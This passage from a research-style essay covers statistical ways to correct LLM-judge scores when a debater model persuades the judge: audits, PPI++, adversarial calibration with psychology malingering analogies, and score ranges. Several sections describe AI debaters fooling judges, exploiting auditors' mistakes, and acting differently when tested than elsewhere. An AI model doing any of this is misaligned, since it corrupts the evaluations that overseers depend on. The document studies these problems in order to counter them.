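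*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* lists three requirements for a random audit: the human labels must be valid, every item must have some chance of selection, and the researcher must know that chance. The audit doesn't need a correct model of the judge, and the chance of selection can differ between items. Suppose a debater has persuaded the judge to accept 7,400 of 10,000 answers, and that 5,400 of the accepted answers and 600 of the 2,600 rejected ones are correct. A researcher who worries most about false acceptances might audit one in ten accepted answers and one in forty rejected ones. That gives 805 labels, of which 555 (69%) mark the answer correct. Counting each label from the accepted group ten times and each from the rejected group forty times gives the true figure of 60%.

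### Combining fresh labels with the judge's verdicts

A researcher who already has the judge's verdicts on every question can use them to reduce the number of labels. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed the refined form of prediction-powered inference whose adjustable weight came up in Fiedler's analysis. For a share of correct answers, it works as follows:

estimate = share correct among labeled answers + weight × (acceptance rate on unlabeled answers − acceptance rate on labeled answers).

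Suppose 58% of the labeled answers are correct, and the judge accepted 72% of the labeled answers and 74% of the unlabeled ones. By chance, the labeled sample contained a slightly smaller share of answers that the judge accepted. A weight of 0.5 adds half of that 2-point difference to the estimate, raising it from 58% to 59%.

If the labeled answers are a random sample of all the answers, the two acceptance rates are equal on average, so the added term averages zero for any weight fixed in advance, however badly the judge performs. The method therefore remains valid even when the predictions are poor, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. A persuasive debater can make the verdicts less useful, but it cannot use them to bias the score.

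The best weight depends on how closely the verdicts follow the truth. With unlimited verdicts, the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues imply that PPI++ needs

labels needed = labels needed without a judge × (1 − MCC²),

where MCC is the correlation between verdicts and truth that Kenton and colleagues used. The next table applies their formulas to a debater that is right 60% of the time and a margin of 5 points. All the labels come from the debater being scored.

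| Judge's sensitivity and false positive rate | No judge | Rogan–Gladen | Weight fixed at 1 | PPI++ with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 369 | 90 | 77 | 72 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 369 | 370 | 215 | 185 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 369 | 1,479 | 369 | 295 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 369 | No estimate | 691 | 369 |

The second and third rows show the judge from the earlier examples before and after persuasion. Persuasion raises the number of labels needed from 185 to 295, but the estimate stays centered on the right value. In the last row the verdicts are worthless. The original method, which uses a weight of 1, then needs nearly twice as many labels as an audit without a judge, while PPI++ sets the weight to zero, which removes the verdicts from the estimate. The researcher has to estimate the weight from the data, so these guarantees hold only approximately in small samples.

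The labels must come from the debater being scored. If they came from the earlier, less persuasive debater, the judge's acceptance rate would differ between the two groups because of persuasion as well as chance. The old debater was right 60% of the time and the judge accepted its answers 62% of the time, while the judge accepts the new debater's answers 74% of the time. A weight of 1 would give 0.60 + 0.12 = 72% for the new debater, which is still right only 60% of the time. The weight of 1/J, which Fiedler showed shared calibration requires, gives the same 77% as before.

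On Fiedler's biology exam questions, the shared correction put the better model 33 points behind. PPI++ with labels for both models correctly put it ahead, by 14.9 points, but the interval (5.9 to 23.7) missed the true lead of 4.8. The judge's J was close to zero for one of the models, so that model's estimate depended almost entirely on its labeled answers, and an unrepresentative set of questions could explain the miss. On the math questions, PPI++ estimated a difference of −0.9 points (−8.4 to 5.9), and the true difference was 0.3.

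### How long a calibration lasts

A calibration describes only one version of the debater. Two of the judges in Wang's experiments deteriorated badly within 100 training steps, so labels collected at the start of such a run soon go out of date. Recalibrating with 295 labels at each of ten stages would take 2,950 labels. A developer who needs only a final score can stop training, freeze the model and audit that version once, but would have no early warning of judge hacking.

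As a compromise, Landesberg and Narayan propose checking an old calibration before reusing it on a new model or in a new period. The researcher collects a small set of trusted labels and compares their average with the score that the old calibration predicts. The researcher reuses the calibration if the gap could be due to chance, and otherwise recalibrates or declines to report a level. The poor and confusing model in their experiment failed this check.

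A small audit reliably detects only large changes. In the persuasion example, where the old calibration gives 77% and the truth is 60%, an audit of 100 answers would detect the gap about 93% of the time, ignoring any uncertainty in the old calibration. It would detect a 5-point gap only about 17% of the time, so passing the audit is weak evidence that little has changed. Errors can also cancel in the average, for example if the old calibration overrates answers with high scores and underrates those with low ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking separately within ten bands of the score, which requires more labels.

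### Calibrating on a debater built to persuade

Another option is to measure the judge's error rates against debaters trained to mislead it before scoring anything. The researcher takes questions with known answers, trains a debater to get wrong answers accepted, and records how often it succeeds. A second model can argue against correct answers, because critics in debate training sometimes learned to make the judge reject nearly everything. The results show how far the judge's false positive rate can rise and its sensitivity can fall.

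Forensic psychologists have long checked their tests against people trying to beat them. People who claim compensation for a brain injury may feign memory problems, so psychologists give them tests that look hard but are easy even for most injured patients. An unusually low score suggests feigning. Lawyers can coach their clients to avoid such scores, so researchers validate the tests on coached simulators, healthy volunteers told to feign an injury and advised how to escape detection.

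Rüsseler, Brett and colleagues (2008), in *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, randomly assigned 123 students and young professionals to four groups. The first did its best, the second feigned a brain injury, and the third feigned one after reading about typical symptoms. The fourth did the same as the third but was also advised to assume that easy-looking tests are easy, to perform consistently and not to do too badly. Another 33 people with real head injuries did their best, and their scores were used to set the cut-offs. The table shows results for a picture-matching test with 100 trials.

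| Score that counts as feigning | Real patients who pass | Feigners caught, no advice about tests | Feigners caught, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 98 | 73% | 88.1% | 67.7% |
| Below 95 | 90% | 62.7% | 42% |

A few sentences of advice lowered the detection rate by about 20 points at both cut-offs. Only 31 people received the advice, so the true effect at the first cut-off could plausibly be from 2 to 39 points. Unlike real claimants, the volunteers also had no money at stake.

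These changes would distort a corrected score just as a persuasive debater does. Suppose 30% of a clinic's claimants are feigning and all the feigners have had this advice. With the first cut-off, the test flags 0.677 × 0.3 + 0.27 × 0.7 = 39% of claimants. Correcting this figure with the detection rate for uncoached feigners gives an estimate of (0.392 − 0.27) / 0.611 = 20% feigning. Using the rate for coached feigners instead gives the true 30%.

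A 2021 meta-analysis by Aparcero and colleagues, summarized in Palo Alto University's *You Can’t Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2*, combined 99 studies of a personality questionnaire with built-in scales for detecting exaggeration. Coaching feigners about the disorder they were faking made no difference, but coaching them about the detection scales helped them evade detection. One scale had been better than another at detecting uncoached feigners, but this coaching reversed their order. The first scale's effect size, the gap between feigners and genuine respondents in standard deviations, fell by 40% to 1.19, while the second's fell by only about 10%, to 1.29. Similarly, a researcher who compares debate judges only on ordinary debaters could choose one that does worse than the alternatives against debaters optimized to persuade it.

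### Whether the stand-in resembles the real thing

A debater built for calibration is also a simulator, and simulators can differ from the people they imitate. *Detection of malingering*, a study of a Chinese version of a standard interview, found that the interview detected 20% of simulators but 85% of a group of patients classified as feigning, with no false positives in either comparison. Calibrating on the simulators would have badly underestimated how well the interview worked on those patients. But such groups may consist mainly of obvious cases, so 85% could be too high for feigners in general.

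With debaters, the error could also go either way. A purpose-built persuader may be more misleading than the model being scored, which makes the calibration too pessimistic. It may also miss a technique that a longer training run would find. The measured false positive rate is therefore a minimum for how often the judge can be fooled. Treating it as a maximum requires an argument that the scored debater has had no more training, ability or access to the judge than the persuader.

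Some psychologists have tried to avoid simulators by estimating accuracy from real claimants without knowing who is feigning. In *Trial 1 versus Trial 2 of the Test of Memory Malingering*, Mossman, Wygant and colleagues (2017) applied a latent class method that Mossman, Wygant and Gervais had used in 2012. The 2017 study covered 1,198 people, assessed mainly for injury claims and lawsuits, who had taken three or four tests of effort. The standard cut-off on the memory test flagged 10.4% of them, but the study estimated that about 30% were feigning, so the cut-off caught only about a third of the feigners.

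The model gave similar results when run with the scores alone and with 181 people classified in advance. This agreement is less reassuring than agreement with blind audit labels would be, because the classifications came from the same kinds of test as the scores. The 146 "definite" feigners had done very badly and the 35 "definite" non-feigners had perfect scores, so skilled feigners would be in neither group.

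The method also has the weakness seen with the three steered judges. When Mossman and colleagues entered both trials of the memory test together, the model equated that test's results with the truth, although other evidence shows that the test misses many feigners. They acknowledge that their accuracy estimates are upper bounds, and that the tests would look more accurate than they are if informed feigners behaved honestly on them and feigned only on other tests. They doubt that most did so, because many of the scores were so low, but accept that some may have.

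### Reporting a range

Researchers who cannot settle on one false positive rate can report every answer consistent with the plausible ones. If the judge accepts 74% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.9, then

θ = (0.74 − false positive rate) / (0.9 − false positive rate).

A false positive rate of 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.54/0.7 = 0.77, and a rate of 0.5 gives 0.24/0.4 = 0.60. If the rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, the true share of correct answers lies between 0.60 and 0.77. This range is wider than many published confidence intervals, but unlike the interval around 0.77, it contains the true share in the persuasion example.

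The lower end depends heavily on the highest false positive rate that the researcher allows.

| Highest plausible false positive rate | Range for the true share |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.73 to 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 to 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 to 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 to 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 to 0.77 |

Uncertainty in the sensitivity widens the range further. If the sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, the range in the third row goes from 0.60–0.77 to 0.53–0.83. The researcher also has to account for sampling error in the acceptance rate.

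*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* accepts ranges of this kind only when something other than the verdicts being corrected justifies the limits. An effective opponent could push the false positive rate below a lower limit taken from an ordinary calibration set. With a rate of 0.1, the true share would be 0.80. A debater built to persuade can justify the upper limit, subject to the doubts about whether it is persuasive enough. Wang's experiments were in effect a calibration of this kind. For six of the seven judges, the final false positive rate against the smaller model exceeded the 74% acceptance rate in this example, so a researcher who used that rate as the upper limit could not rule out that every accepted answer was wrong.

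The limits on the judge's error rates can differ between questions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into a constrained statistical model and includes a version in which the judge's performance varies across groups of outputs. In debate, a researcher could allow a high false positive rate on subjects where persuasion works well and a lower one where the judge can check quotations. The overall range would be narrower if there were good evidence for the stricter limits.

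A range can still support a decision. If a developer requires at least 55% accuracy, a range of 60% to 77% is enough. If the requirement is 65%, the developer needs audit labels. Overlapping ranges don't establish a ranking between two debaters, even if one has a much higher raw score.

### When audit labels are wrong or unavailable

The first two designs depend on accurate labels. As with the imperfect answer key, shared mistakes inflate the score. For a debater that is right on 60% of two-option questions and auditors who are wrong on 10%, the audit score is 58% if their errors are independent and 70% if the debater is also wrong on every question the auditors get wrong. Blind auditing prevents the debater from causing the auditors' mistakes during the debate, but the debater and auditors may still share a popular misconception.

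Collecting more labels reduces sampling error but not the error from wrong labels. If an audit gives a score of 60% and up to 10% of its labels may be wrong, the range described by Resnick and colleagues runs from 50% to 70% before sampling error. Sampling error adds 5 points on either side with 370 labels and 3 points with 1,025, but the 10 points on either side from wrong labels remain. Past a certain point, the researcher gains more by having several experts examine each question carefully than by examining more questions.

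Experts may be unable to answer the hardest questions without help, and those are the questions where debate would be most useful. Leaving them out violates the random audit's requirement that every question have a chance of being selected. If experts can label 70% of questions and the debater is right on 60% of those, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 42% (0.7 × 0.6), if it is wrong on all the others, to 72%, if it is right on all of them. Giving a single figure requires assuming that the debater is equally accurate on the questions experts can label and those they can't, but it has more freedom to mislead where nobody can check it.

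Giving auditors more time or access to other sources may increase the share they can label. But at 20 minutes each, as in the study by Recchia and colleagues, 370 labels take more than 120 hours, and the labels may still be unreliable. Help from an AI model brings back the original problem if that model makes the same mistakes as the debater or has learned to persuade people. Auditors who read the debate become additional judges. Researchers can also use questions that are hard for the auditors but have answers on record, such as those about hidden stories. They must then assume that the results carry over to questions without recorded answers.

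### When the audit becomes a target

Even a sound audit loses value when developers optimize against it. The mildest form of this is choosing the version with the best audit score. Suppose a developer audits ten versions of a debater with 370 fresh labels each, and all ten are right 60% of the time. The highest of the ten scores will be about 64% on average, because it comes from the version with the luckiest sample. A new audit of the chosen version removes this bias.

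Using audit labels as training rewards is riskier, because the debater can learn any pattern in the auditors' mistakes, just as it could with expert labels. In the example with 10% wrong labels, the audit score could rise from 58% to 70% with no change in true accuracy. A fresh random sample would not reveal this, because the same auditors would make the same kinds of mistakes. Keeping some auditors out of training helps only if their errors differ from the other auditors' errors, and only as much as they differ. A stronger check would use labels from another source, such as experiments or events that later settle the question.

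Calibration on a purpose-built persuader can also become unreliable once its methods are known. Mossman and colleagues note that people facing an assessment can learn about the memory test from court documents and Wikipedia, and then take care not to score too low. A debater could likewise behave well on the test and differently elsewhere if its training data include the questions, the persuader's transcripts or an account of the scoring rule. Researchers can delay this by keeping the questions private and writing new ones for each round, but this adds work to a design that already requires training a second model.
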